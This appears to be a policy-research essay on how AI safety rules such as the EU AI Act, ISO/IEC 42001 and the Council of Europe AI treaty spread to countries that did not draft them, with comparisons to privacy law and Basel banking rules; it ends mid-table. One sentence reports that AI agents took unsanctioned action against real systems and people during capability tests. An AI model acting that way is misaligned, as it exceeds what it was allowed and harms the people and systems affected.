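# How quickly AI safety requirements spread to countries that did not help write them

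## Who writes AI safety rules, who does not, and how delay is measured

AI safety requirements are rules meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence systems. They set out steps for companies that build, sell or use these systems, such as assessing risks before release or reporting serious incidents to an authority. Some are law and some are voluntary. A fairly small group of governments, regional bodies and expert committees drafts most of them, and other countries adopt them later, in part, or not at all. Political scientists study this as policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a rule changes the chance that others adopt it.

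The speed of that process matters because AI systems reach countries whether or not those countries have rules for them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, while the risks are global. A country is a non-drafting state for an instrument if it had neither a vote nor a negotiating seat when others wrote it, though it may well have helped write a different one.

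### Four kinds of instrument and their authors

The leading example of a statute, or binding law, is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems and has a separate tier of obligations for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. The European Commission drafted it, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amended and passed it. Foreign governments and companies could comment and lobby, but no foreign government had a vote. That makes 166 of the 193 UN members non-drafting states for the Act, including some whose companies must obey it when they sell into the EU.

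A technical standard describes how to do something, and firms follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures that an organisation maintains around its AI. An outside auditor can certify the system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, issue the standard jointly, and their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote it. The subcommittee's chair, Wael William Diab, described its membership principle as "one country one vote" in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (2024).

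That principle holds at the ballot, but the ballot comes late. Under the procedure that ISO describes on its website, a new project needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, at least five of whom must nominate experts. A working group then writes the drafts, and its experts act as individuals, not as national delegates. Participating members comment and vote on the committee draft. Only after that does the text go to every full ISO member for three months, including countries that never joined the committee. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A two-month yes-or-no ballot on the final draft uses the same thresholds. (A single new edition of the ISO and IEC rules replaced the older ones on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), so the details describe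 the period in which SC 42 wrote 42001.)

Not every country can vote on ISO standards. ISO has 173 national members in three categories. Full members vote, correspondent members may attend as observers, and subscriber members, typically from smaller economies, take no part in drafting. Keeping a participating seat on a committee also takes work. Under the older rules, according to the Cypriot standards body CYS, a country that missed one ballot on a draft standard dropped to observer status in that committee for a year.

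SC 42 approved the project plan for 42001 in October 2020. That December, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members on the committee's page. By February 2024, two months after the standard was published, Diab counted 39 and 25. The committee thus gained a net eight participating members after it had settled what the standard would be, though some of them may have joined in time to vote on the drafts. Fewer countries hold the posts that steer the work. In the list of officers that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) published that November, people from eleven countries held seventeen posts. The United States and Japan had three each, while Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia had none.

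In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of practice for developers of advanced AI systems. The G7 governments and the EU agreed the text and left each jurisdiction to choose how to apply it, as UNCTAD notes. Other countries can join a Friends Group that supports the process, which gives them a forum but no vote on the current code.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. States that ratify this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must give it effect at home and keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the text with invited outsiders, including non-member states. The Committee of Ministers, where only the 46 members sit, then formally adopted it.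 The invited states count as drafting states because they helped negotiate the text, even though they had no final vote.

### Counting the outsiders

The best-known figure for exclusion comes from a tally by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which UNCTAD repeated in 2025. It covers seven initiatives from outside the UN system:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
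- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe treaty (2022–2024)
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Seven of the 193 UN members take part in all of the seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Another 118, mostly in the Global South, take part in none, and the remaining 68 take part in some.

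The top figure is less striking than it looks because one of the seven initiatives is a statement by G7 leaders, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it measures only whether a government was party to at least one text in this sample, not whether it helped write one. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) records, for example, that Egypt and Peru adhere to the OECD principles without belonging to the OECD. Six of the seven initiatives are also non-binding declarations or principles.

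The number of countries that had no part in writing the rules depends mainly on which documents are counted. The tally leaves out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which comes from an organisation with 194 member states. Including it would reduce the number to a handful, while counting only the EU AI Act would raise it to 166. The UN has since widened its role. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI in February 2026. The panel assesses evidence but does not write rules.

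Different instruments leave out different countries because their membership rules differ. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides forums with restricted membership into those that select members by economic standing (the G7, G20 and OECD) and those that select by region (the EU, the Council of Europe and the African Union). The economic forums have been fairly open to volunteers from outside, while many regional ones limit themselves to their own territory.

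The Council of Europe treaty falls between the two because a regional body produced it, but eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. Schwab and colleagues point out that none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee only in 2025, after the Council of Europe had adopted the text and opened it for signature, so they could follow the treaty's progress but could no longer change it.

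The five Latin American countries that helped negotiate the treaty did not sign it quickly either. None had signed by July 2025, ten months after it opened for signature. The treaty had 16 signatories by then, and Okolo and Raji found no Latin American, African or developing Asian country among them. One treaty over a short period cannot show that helping to draft rules makes no difference to how quickly a country adopts them, but it is a reason not to assume that drafters adopt first.

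Participation in SC 42 looks quite different from participation in the treaty talks. China, absent from those talks, convenes the working group on computational methods. A South African co-leads the joint group on language processing on behalf of a partner committee. Singapore is a participating member, according to its media and technology regulator, IMDA. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (Enterprise Singapore, 2026) describes how the country hosted the subcommittee's plenary in April 2026 and proposed a new standard for testing generative AI there. The parent committee for information technology, JTC 1, listed Nigeria as a participating member and Peru as an observer for its May 2026 plenary (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), although Peru had negotiated the treaty and Nigeria had not.

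Some indices now treat SC 42 membership as a sign of standing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses participating membership as one test of how far a country takes part in international AI governance. This yes-or-no marker is easy to check, but it gives the same credit to a country that chairs a working group and to one that only returns its ballots on time.

### From publication to first enforcement

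Between the publication of a rule and its working effect in another country lie several separate events, and each has its own date.

| Stage | What happens | What the date can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the original | The drafting body releases the final text | Earlier drafts may already have spread |
| Official translation | A government or national standards body issues the text in a working language | Countries that share the language skip this stage |
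| National draft | A ministry or legislator puts forward a local version | Many drafts never pass |
| Enactment | The legislature or agency adopts the rule | Duties may start much later |
| Entry into force | The rule becomes law | Some duties may still have later start dates |
| First enforcement | An authority investigates, orders a change or fines | A lack of cases can mean compliance or an idle regulator |

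The sequence fits statutes best. Countries sign a treaty and then ratify it, and the Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications, at least three from member states, before it takes effect for any party. For a standard, the closest equivalent to enactment is when a national standards body issues its own version.

Adoption lag is the time between two named stages, usually the publication of the original and a later event in the adopting country:

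lag = (date of the chosen stage in the adopting country) − (date of the chosen stage of the original)

The measured delay depends on which start and end dates are used. The Council of Europe's AI convention could plausibly be dated from its adoption in May 2024 or its opening for signature that September. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, so any of the three could be the start date. The choice of end date matters even more. Four AI bills, since consolidated, passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024, and Okolo and Raji, whose account runs to mid-2025, described them as still pending. Nigeria's delay can therefore be measured up to the national draft, but the wait for enactment was still growing in mid-2025.

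The measured delay can be negative if it is counted from a rule's final text. Brazil's Bill 2338 dates from 2023 and sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, but the EU did not finish its Act until 2024. Counted from the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, Brazil's delay is about two years. When a rule spends years in public negotiation, the first official draft is often the better starting point.

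Measures of delay must include countries that have not yet adopted a rule. Two years after a rule appears, every country that has adopted it did so within two years, so an average over adopters alone makes the rule seem to spread quickly even if few countries have adopted it. For the other countries, we know only that adoption will take more than two years, if it happens at all.

### Depth

Depth is how much of the original's substance the adopted version keeps. Its four parts are the duties themselves, whom they bind, their legal force, and whether anyone can enforce them. A country can adopt quickly by dropping the hard parts, and a table of lags will rank it above a country that took longer and kept them.

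Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force" in regulating general-purpose AI. They coded individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions covered all four areas, but only five had more than one provision in each. No jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The study is a working draft and covers jurisdictions chosen for having some weight in AI regulation, so rules elsewhere are probably less developed. It measures how strong each country's rules are, but a depth score for diffusion also needs to measure how closely each duty follows the foreign original.

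An invented example shows how such a score works. Suppose the original rules contain ten duties, and a coder checks whether the adopted version includes each duty, applies it to the same parties, makes it law, and lets an authority enforce it. Country A issues voluntary guidance after six months, covering all ten duties for the same parties. Country B passes a law after thirty months, covering six of the duties for the same parties, with a regulator that can issue fines. On lag alone, A is five times as fast. With one point for each check, A scores 20 out of 40 and B scores 24, so they look similar. If a duty counts only when it passes all four checks, A scores zero out of ten and B scores six.

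The strict count undervalues voluntary codes that companies do follow, so a fair record would show the four parts alongside any total. But it suits requirements that cost firms money or delay a release, where guidance is easy to ignore. It also changes the measured lag. If adoption requires a minimum depth, Country A, whose lag would otherwise be six months, has not yet adopted the rule, and its lag is still growing.

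## Why governments adopt rules they did not write

A country's reasons for adopting a rule partly determine how long it waits and how much of the rule it keeps. A government that needs access to a foreign market has a deadline and a checklist, unlike one that wants to see results first. Political scientists usually sort the reasons into four mechanisms: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett set these out in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), on the spread of free markets and democracy. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested a similar list on American cities in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008).

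### Four mechanisms

A government learns when it looks at what a rule did elsewhere and changes its view of whether the rule works. This is slow, because the first country has to pass the rule and enforce it for a while before others can study its effects. If governments are learning, adoption should follow successes and avoid failures, and later versions should correct earlier mistakes. Very little of this can have happened with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, according to Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026). The EU has also postponed the Act's most important provisions, as World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports. Governments that borrowed from the Act before August 2026 had its text but almost no record of its effects.

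When a country changes its rules, competitors that sell similar goods or court the same investors may feel they have to match it. Direct rivals respond quickly and other countries hardly at all, so adoption should follow trade and investment rivalry more closely than geography or language. Competition can loosen rules as well as tighten them. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act because they feared that lighter American rules would leave Europe behind. The delay that followed fits this mechanism, but World Commerce Review cautions that public sources cannot separate outside pressure from genuine difficulties in implementing the Act.

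Under coercion, a stronger government or an international lender attaches a reward or a penalty to adoption. Adoptions cluster around loan agreements and trade deadlines, among countries that depend on the same partner. Their texts stay close to what that partner asked for, though enforcement may fade once the reward is secure. The usual example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data can flow from the EU to another country without extra safeguards only if the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, which finds that country's protection "essentially equivalent". ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* points out that Japan already had a privacy law and still had to accept supplementary rules for European data. The AI Act has no adequacy procedure, so the EU has only the Act's direct reach over foreign firms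 and whatever it can obtain through trade agreements.

Governments emulate when they adopt a rule because respected or similar countries have it and having it marks them as modern or responsible, with little regard for evidence of its effects. They adopt the rule soon after a prominent country does, and it spreads among countries that share a region, language or legal tradition. The wording is often close to the original, but the government may never provide the staff and money to enforce it. Peru may be an example. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes two Peruvian AI laws that echo the EU's, seventeen further bills, and analysts' warnings that the country lacks the oversight to make them work. Weak enforcement is only a hint of emulation, though, because a poor country that had studied the rule and liked it would also have trouble enforcing it.

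Shipan and Volden studied the spread of three kinds of anti-smoking rule among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found signs of all four mechanisms: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. The effect of imitating larger cities faded soonest. Smaller cities were more open to competition, imitation and coercion, while larger ones were better at learning from others. If countries behave the same way, small states that did not help draft the rules should adopt them soon after a powerful country acts, or not for a long time, and states with big ministries should adopt altered versions later. Countries may well behave differently, though, because American cities share a language and a constitution, and state legislatures can overrule them.

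### Telling diffusion from a common cause

When several countries pass similar laws within a few years, they may be reacting separately to the same problem, which can be mistaken for diffusion. The sociologist Max Weber's example was a street where many people open umbrellas at the same moment because of the rain, not because they are copying one another.

Governments may adopt similar rules because they are responding to the same event. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments everywhere had to form a view of it at about the same time. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that the release prompted EU legislators to add a new category, general-purpose models, to a bill they were already negotiating. If another country began work on rules for such models in 2023, it may have been following the EU, or both may have been responding to ChatGPT.

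Shared vocabulary makes it harder to tell whether one country copied another's law. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that the Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, and that regulators in many places draw on the same ideas about risk. Two laws with matching definitions may therefore both have taken them from the OECD.

The timing of new laws alone cannot show whether countries are following the EU or reacting to the same technology. Suppose 100 countries have no AI law when a new chatbot appears, and 20 of them pass one in the next two years. Half of the 100 trade heavily with the EU. If ten adopters come from each half, the chatbot explains the timing as well as the EU does. If sixteen are EU trading partners and four are not, ties to Europe probably matter. Even then, the trading partners may have legislated sooner because they are richer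 and use more AI, so it is fairer to compare countries with similar incomes and AI use.

Similar wording is better evidence of borrowing than timing. Two governments could easily decide independently that developers should test their models, but they are unlikely to choose independently the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, or to list the same high-risk uses in the same order. Drafting dates help too. Almada observes that Colorado and the Council of Europe both adopted their AI texts before the EU formally adopted its Act, but introduced them after the EU had proposed its own, so they may still have drawn on it.

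Forecasters need to know which process is at work, because if countries influence one another, each adoption raises the odds of the next, but if they are reacting to events, ten adoptions are little help in predicting the eleventh, and the next serious incident matters more. In mid-2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. A wave of testing rules in 2027 could owe more to those disclosures than to anything the EU did.

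### Bradford's conditions, applied to AI

The Brussels Effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes how EU rules spread abroad through companies. When the EU sets a strict rule, firms comply in order to sell there, and some find it cheaper to apply the rule everywhere than to run two versions of a product, which is the de facto effect. Firms that have paid to comply then have a reason to lobby their own governments for the same rule, so that it binds their local competitors too. When those governments copy it into law, the effect is de jure.

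Almada lists the five conditions that Bradford sets for this. AI meets the first, a market too large to abandon, fairly easily. The EU has 450 million consumers, and the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay and broadly comply even in their US operations. The record on the second condition, regulatory capacity, is mixed. The Commission has hired lawyers and engineers for its AI Office, but according to World Commerce Review, the system for checking compliance with the Act's transparency duties was not ready when those duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

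Third, EU rules must be strict enough that a firm meeting them also satisfies regulators elsewhere. Almada doubts this for fundamental rights, where the EU's powers are limited and another country could easily set stricter requirements. Fourth, demand must be inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or less capable. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected this to hold for some AI products.

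The fifth condition is that the product be hard to divide into European and non-European versions. Most of the disagreement about AI is over this condition. Bradford thinks AI still meets it. In a *New York Times* essay, summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trump vs Global Regulation*, she argued that American deregulation cannot shield American firms from EU rules and that companies find separate policies costly.

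### The divisibility dispute

Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in an April 2026 essay, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that the comparison with privacy fails. To comply with the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that collect, store and process data, and after that it made no economic sense to keep a weaker parallel system for other countries. AI firms can ship the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers the full risk assessment and customers elsewhere the minimum that local law requires. This costs little because the expensive part, training the model, is already done.

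Schwab and colleagues also summarise the opposing view of M. V. Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Iradukunda argues that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

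The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where mitigation may eventually require changes to the model, provided the EU specifies those changes early enough. Some of the Code's measures do change the model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering and cleaning the training data among the possible mitigations. A developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data to comply with the Code would need a second training run to give other countries an unfiltered model, and few would pay for one. Signatories must also judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they proceed with it, and a decision to stop development would affect every country.

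Other parts of the Code are easy to apply in one region only. A report to the AI Office stays in Brussels unless the company shares it. Filters on a chatbot's answers and checks on who may open an account fall between these extremes, because a company can in principle switch them on by region. Products built on top of a model are even easier to vary by region. Crum describes AI applications as plug-ins that businesses adapt for particular users and can swap for one another, without the network effects that tie people to a social platform.

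Some of the paperwork Europe requires is available everywhere, however, because developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a published summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and others had recently released models. This gap matters to countries that did not help write the rules, because many of them use Chinese models. A baseline that depends on developers' cooperation with Brussels reaches only the countries and users served by the developers that cooperate.

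Christoph's earlier essay treats divisibility as something regulators can influence. A company preparing its first safety report under the Code can write it for Europe alone or in a form other regulators can use. If every report named the model version, the evaluators' access and methods, and the hazards they covered, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge the results without repeating the tests. The easier this becomes, the further the EU's requirements should spread, although countries that want to build their own testing industry may still prefer their own rules.

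Even a complete de facto effect would give a state that did not help draft the rules less than a law would. Its residents would get the filtered model on the day of release, but its government would receive no incident reports and have no power to investigate. On a strict measure of depth, the state would have adopted none of the rules.

### What company disclosures show

The most widely quoted evidence for a de facto effect comes from a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. It found that 47 per cent of the companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. These non-EU companies are a much smaller share of the full sample. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington* reports that 13 per cent of all the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those mention the Act.

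2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 non-EU companies, or 3 per cent of the sample, cite the Act. About 34 of them (35 per cent) are American, and nearly 40 per cent are information technology firms. The Foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

A citation shows that a company knows about the Act and considers it relevant enough to mention. It does not show that the company complies, that it treats customers in Nairobi as it treats customers in Paris, or that it acted voluntarily. Hajdari reports that the non-EU firms citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later reports that the Act binds non-EU firms whose systems people use in the EU. The second statement is accurate for any company with European users, and those companies are the most likely to cite the Act.

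In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf separates direct legal reach from other ways EU standards spread. AI World gives the full list: extraterritorial application, voluntary adoption by companies, copying by legislatures, and incorporation into international standards. The Foundation's 47 per cent mixes the first two, and of these only voluntary adoption could be a Brussels Effect in Bradford's sense.

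The data also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes the wider dataset as a mix of public disclosures and survey responses, which favours large firms with compliance departments. Those firms' practices are weaker than their written policies. Hajdari reports that non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on board oversight and AI strategy, but that fewer than one in four companies, even among those most engaged with the Act, check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Thomson Reuters reports that 72 per cent of companies in the dataset conduct no AI impact assessment. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* also distinguishes influence from impact. A better test would compare the same company's safeguards and documents inside and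 outside Europe.

### The case against a world template

Almada (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* that the Act is unlikely to become a "gold standard" because of its unusual legal architecture and the geopolitics around it. For most countries, copying it may be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local concerns. According to his 2025 article, many countries lack the technical and legal staff to carry out the Act's provisions, while others have the staff but would rather show independence from Brussels or follow a different ally.

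Crum objects that much of the Act's text sets out procedures and leaves the content for later. A provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, usually assesses its own compliance, and relies on technical standards that European bodies are still writing. A country that copied those articles today would be copying references to standards that do not yet exist. The banned uses, the registration system and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine do have definite content, and Crum thinks the bans are the most likely to spread. He expects what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance, in which regulators, including the EU's, watch one another and borrow selectively.

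Like the AI Act, the GDPR relies heavily on procedures, such as impact assessments and record-keeping, yet dozens of countries copied it. Unfinished standards delay copying but do not rule it out, since countries can adopt the finished versions later. Crum's assessment is a prediction based on the Act's design, made when the Act was a year old. But in September 2026, Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) found that many of the issues that matter most to AI providers were still unclear.

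ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that poorer countries should not want the template. It calls the Brussels Effect "regulatory imperialism" because countries with no voice in the rules adopt them under economic pressure, then bear compliance costs that their firms and regulators cannot afford. Its strongest evidence is how little these countries have gained in return. India, Kenya and South Africa all passed privacy laws in the GDPR's style but had received no adequacy decision when ITIF wrote. Of the sixteen decisions it counted, only Argentina's and Uruguay's went to countries in the Global South.

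ITIF's evidence on economic harm is weaker. It cites a study in which tighter data restrictions cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1 per cent and Indonesia's by 7.8 per cent between 2013 and 2018, but most of that period came before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. It also cites a finding that EU recognition of a country's data protection as adequate raised its digital trade by up to 14 per cent. If that is right, much of the loss comes from the EU withholding recognition, and a country that rejected EU-style rules altogether could not obtain it.

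For AI, the cost depends on which duties a country copies. Duties on the developers of the largest models fall mainly on foreign companies, so a country with no such developer imposes little on its own firms by adopting them. Rules for high-risk uses fall on local banks, hospitals and employers, so ITIF's worry about compliance costs is more justified there. But the analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, holds that countries without frontier developers can do little to constrain model development and should concentrate on how people use the models. A government that accepts both arguments has a reason to choose a few deployment rules it can enforce. This is close to ITIF's advice to reject wholesale adoption and work out flexible rules with neighbouring countries.

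### The 2022 forecast and the record since

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They judged both a de facto and a de jure Brussels Effect likely for parts of the Act. They argued that governments would copy the EU's rules for any of four reasons: they might think the blueprint was good, encounter it in international negotiations, want to spare firms that already complied with it from a second set of rules, or respond to EU incentives such as trade rules.

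| Forecast in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms will sell some EU-compliant high-risk systems abroad, such as medical devices and worker-management tools | Untested, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties |
| Developers of foundation models (now usually called general-purpose models) may also adapt to EU rules | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with elements of the Code, by Hajdari's account |
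| Other jurisdictions will adopt some EU-inspired rules | Partly right: Almada sees EU influence in Colorado's law and Brazil's bill, but lighter duties in South Korea and Japan |
| China is likelier than the United States to copy EU rules | Doubtful: China has largely followed its own path, while a US state borrowed from the Act |
| A "Washington Effect" is unlikely, because US law will not be stricter than the EU's | Right about strictness, but American pressure may have helped to loosen the EU's rules |

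Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast did best on general-purpose models. They noted that legislators might add requirements for these models, and that developers might adapt even without such requirements. The forecast was weakest on politics, where they considered whether American rules could spread by being stricter but gave less weight to the possibility that a lighter regime could weaken the EU's own rules. The Act's most demanding part, the binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, has not yet spread to any other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues mapped.

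Some of the forecast cannot be scored, because its summary calls effects "likely" or gives them a "modest chance" without dates, so a slow start does not count against it. A more cautious prediction from the same year has held up better so far. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels Effect. According to Crum's summary, Alex Engler thought that companies would differ widely in how far they could separate their European operations from the rest.

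## How long earlier rules took to reach outsiders

AI rules are too new to show how long a rule takes to reach most of the world. Data privacy laws, bank capital rules and management-system certificates have had decades to spread, and researchers have counted the adopters of each, but in different ways. A country counts as adopting a privacy law when its legislature passes one, Basel III when its bank regulations meet a list of conditions, and ISO 9001 when at least one organisation there holds a certificate.

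### Data privacy laws

A data privacy law limits what organisations may do with information about people. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, three years after the German state of Hesse passed its own. By March 2025, 172 countries had such a law (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

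The number of data privacy laws grew slowly for a long time and then steeply, as the decade totals in Greenleaf and Cottier's *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws* show.

| Decade | New countries with a law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 10 |
| 1980s | 10 | 20 |
| 1990s | 20 | 40 |
| 2000s | 40 | 80 |
| 2010s | 62 | 142 |

The number of countries with such a law rose above 100, a little over half the number of UN members, between 2013 and 2015, about forty years after Sweden passed its law. Since 2020, countries have passed new laws at a rate well above the 52-year average but below the 6.2 a year of the 2010s, so the yearly number has probably peaked. But fewer countries now lack a law, so the chance that any one of them passes one in a given year may still be rising.

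Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The total rose from 142 at the end of 2019 to only 145 at the start of 2021, and Greenleaf suggested at the time that the pandemic was slowing the pace. The total then reached 157 by mid-March 2022, according to Greenleaf's *Now 157 Countries*. A forecast based only on 2020 would have predicted far too few laws, and one based only on 2021 would have predicted too many.

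The dates suggest that the EU's GDPR played a smaller role in this rapid growth than it is usually credited with. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but the reporter Mike Swift, in *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (2023), gives totals of 76 countries in 2011 and 132 in 2019, so much of the acceleration came before it. The GDPR explains the content of later laws better than it explains why so many countries wanted one. Greenleaf told Swift that it was generally the most important influence on a country's new or revised law, but that "which bits of the GDPR are emulated varies a great deal". European influence could still go back further, because a 1995 EU directive had already restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weak protection. According to CEPA, many countries prefer European-style rules because they share Europe's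 concerns and want to keep data flowing with Europe.

Income and region also affected the timing. UNCTAD reported in 2023 that 71 per cent of all countries had privacy laws, but only 48 per cent of the least developed countries did. Africa was catching up quickly, with the share rising from 50 per cent of countries in early 2020 to 61 per cent two years later. Greenleaf found no shared objection to privacy law among the 36 UN members that had neither a law nor a bill in 2023. They included nine Pacific island states, from a region where no country had a privacy law.

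Greenleaf's total is higher than others because he uses a broad definition. He includes laws that cover only the private sector, as in Singapore, or only the public sector, as in Yemen. In *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted comprehensive laws and found 28 fewer countries than Greenleaf's 172. In 2023 UNCTAD counted 137 countries and Greenleaf counted 162. Early totals also tend to be too low. Greenleaf counted 76 countries in 2011, but the decade table, which he compiled later, lists 80 with laws by the end of 2009. Trackers of AI laws will probably also miss some early adopters.

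Countries can pass a law well before it has any effect. Malaysia was among the first Asian countries to pass a privacy law, in 2010, but did not bring it into force until 2013. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and only later issued the rules needed to bring it into force, as the IAPP notes. Some laws may never have much effect. Greenleaf observed that Cambodia's July 2025 draft still had no data protection authority and left much of the detail to dozens of later regulations.

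A country's first privacy law can also be out of date. Albania passed one in 2008 and replaced it in December 2024 with a law that explicitly follows the GDPR. Albania's adoption date is therefore 2008 if any privacy law counts, but six and a half years after the GDPR began to apply if only GDPR-style laws count. Such replacements are now common. Greenleaf concluded for the first time in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws mattered more than first laws, even though twelve countries had passed their first law in 2023 and 2024.

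Privacy treaties spread much more slowly than national laws. Greenleaf noted in August 2025 that only 16 of the African Union's 55 member states had joined its Malabo Convention, adopted in 2014, although most African countries had their own privacy law. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention opened for signature in 2018 and in May 2025 still needed five more ratifications to enter into force. A government can write a national law to suit itself and amend it later, while a treaty binds it to an agreed text and brings little extra benefit if the national law already satisfies its trading partners. This makes the slow signing of the Council of Europe's AI convention less surprising.

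Forecasts have been too optimistic even for such a regular curve. In January 2020, Greenleaf and Cottier projected that more than 200 countries and self-governing territories would have privacy laws by the end of the decade. That required at least 58 more in ten years, but by November 2025, almost six years later, Greenleaf had counted 32 more. In 2023 he thought privacy laws would probably become ubiquitous within the decade. In June 2025 he estimated that universal coverage was about eight years away at the current rate, and he expected a few countries, perhaps North Korea, to resist.

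### Bank capital rules outside the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank regulators that writes minimum standards for banks. Its decisions have no legal force, but its members promise to put them into national law. Countries outside the Committee have made no such promise. The standards are meant for banks that operate internationally, and many of these countries have none.

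The Committee's first agreement, Basel I (1988), required banks to have capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their loans and other assets. Basel II (2004) added a charge for operational risk, such as fraud or system failure, and let more banks calculate their requirements with their own models. Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised the quality and quantity of capital and added rules on borrowing and on access to cash.

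The best record of what outsiders did with these rules is *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018), a May 2018 survey of 100 jurisdictions that were not members of the Basel Committee. All 100 had some version of the risk-based capital rule. Sixty used the main elements of Basel III, ten used Basel II, and thirty still used Basel I, thirty years after its publication.

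| Rule | What it requires | Non-members with the rule, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
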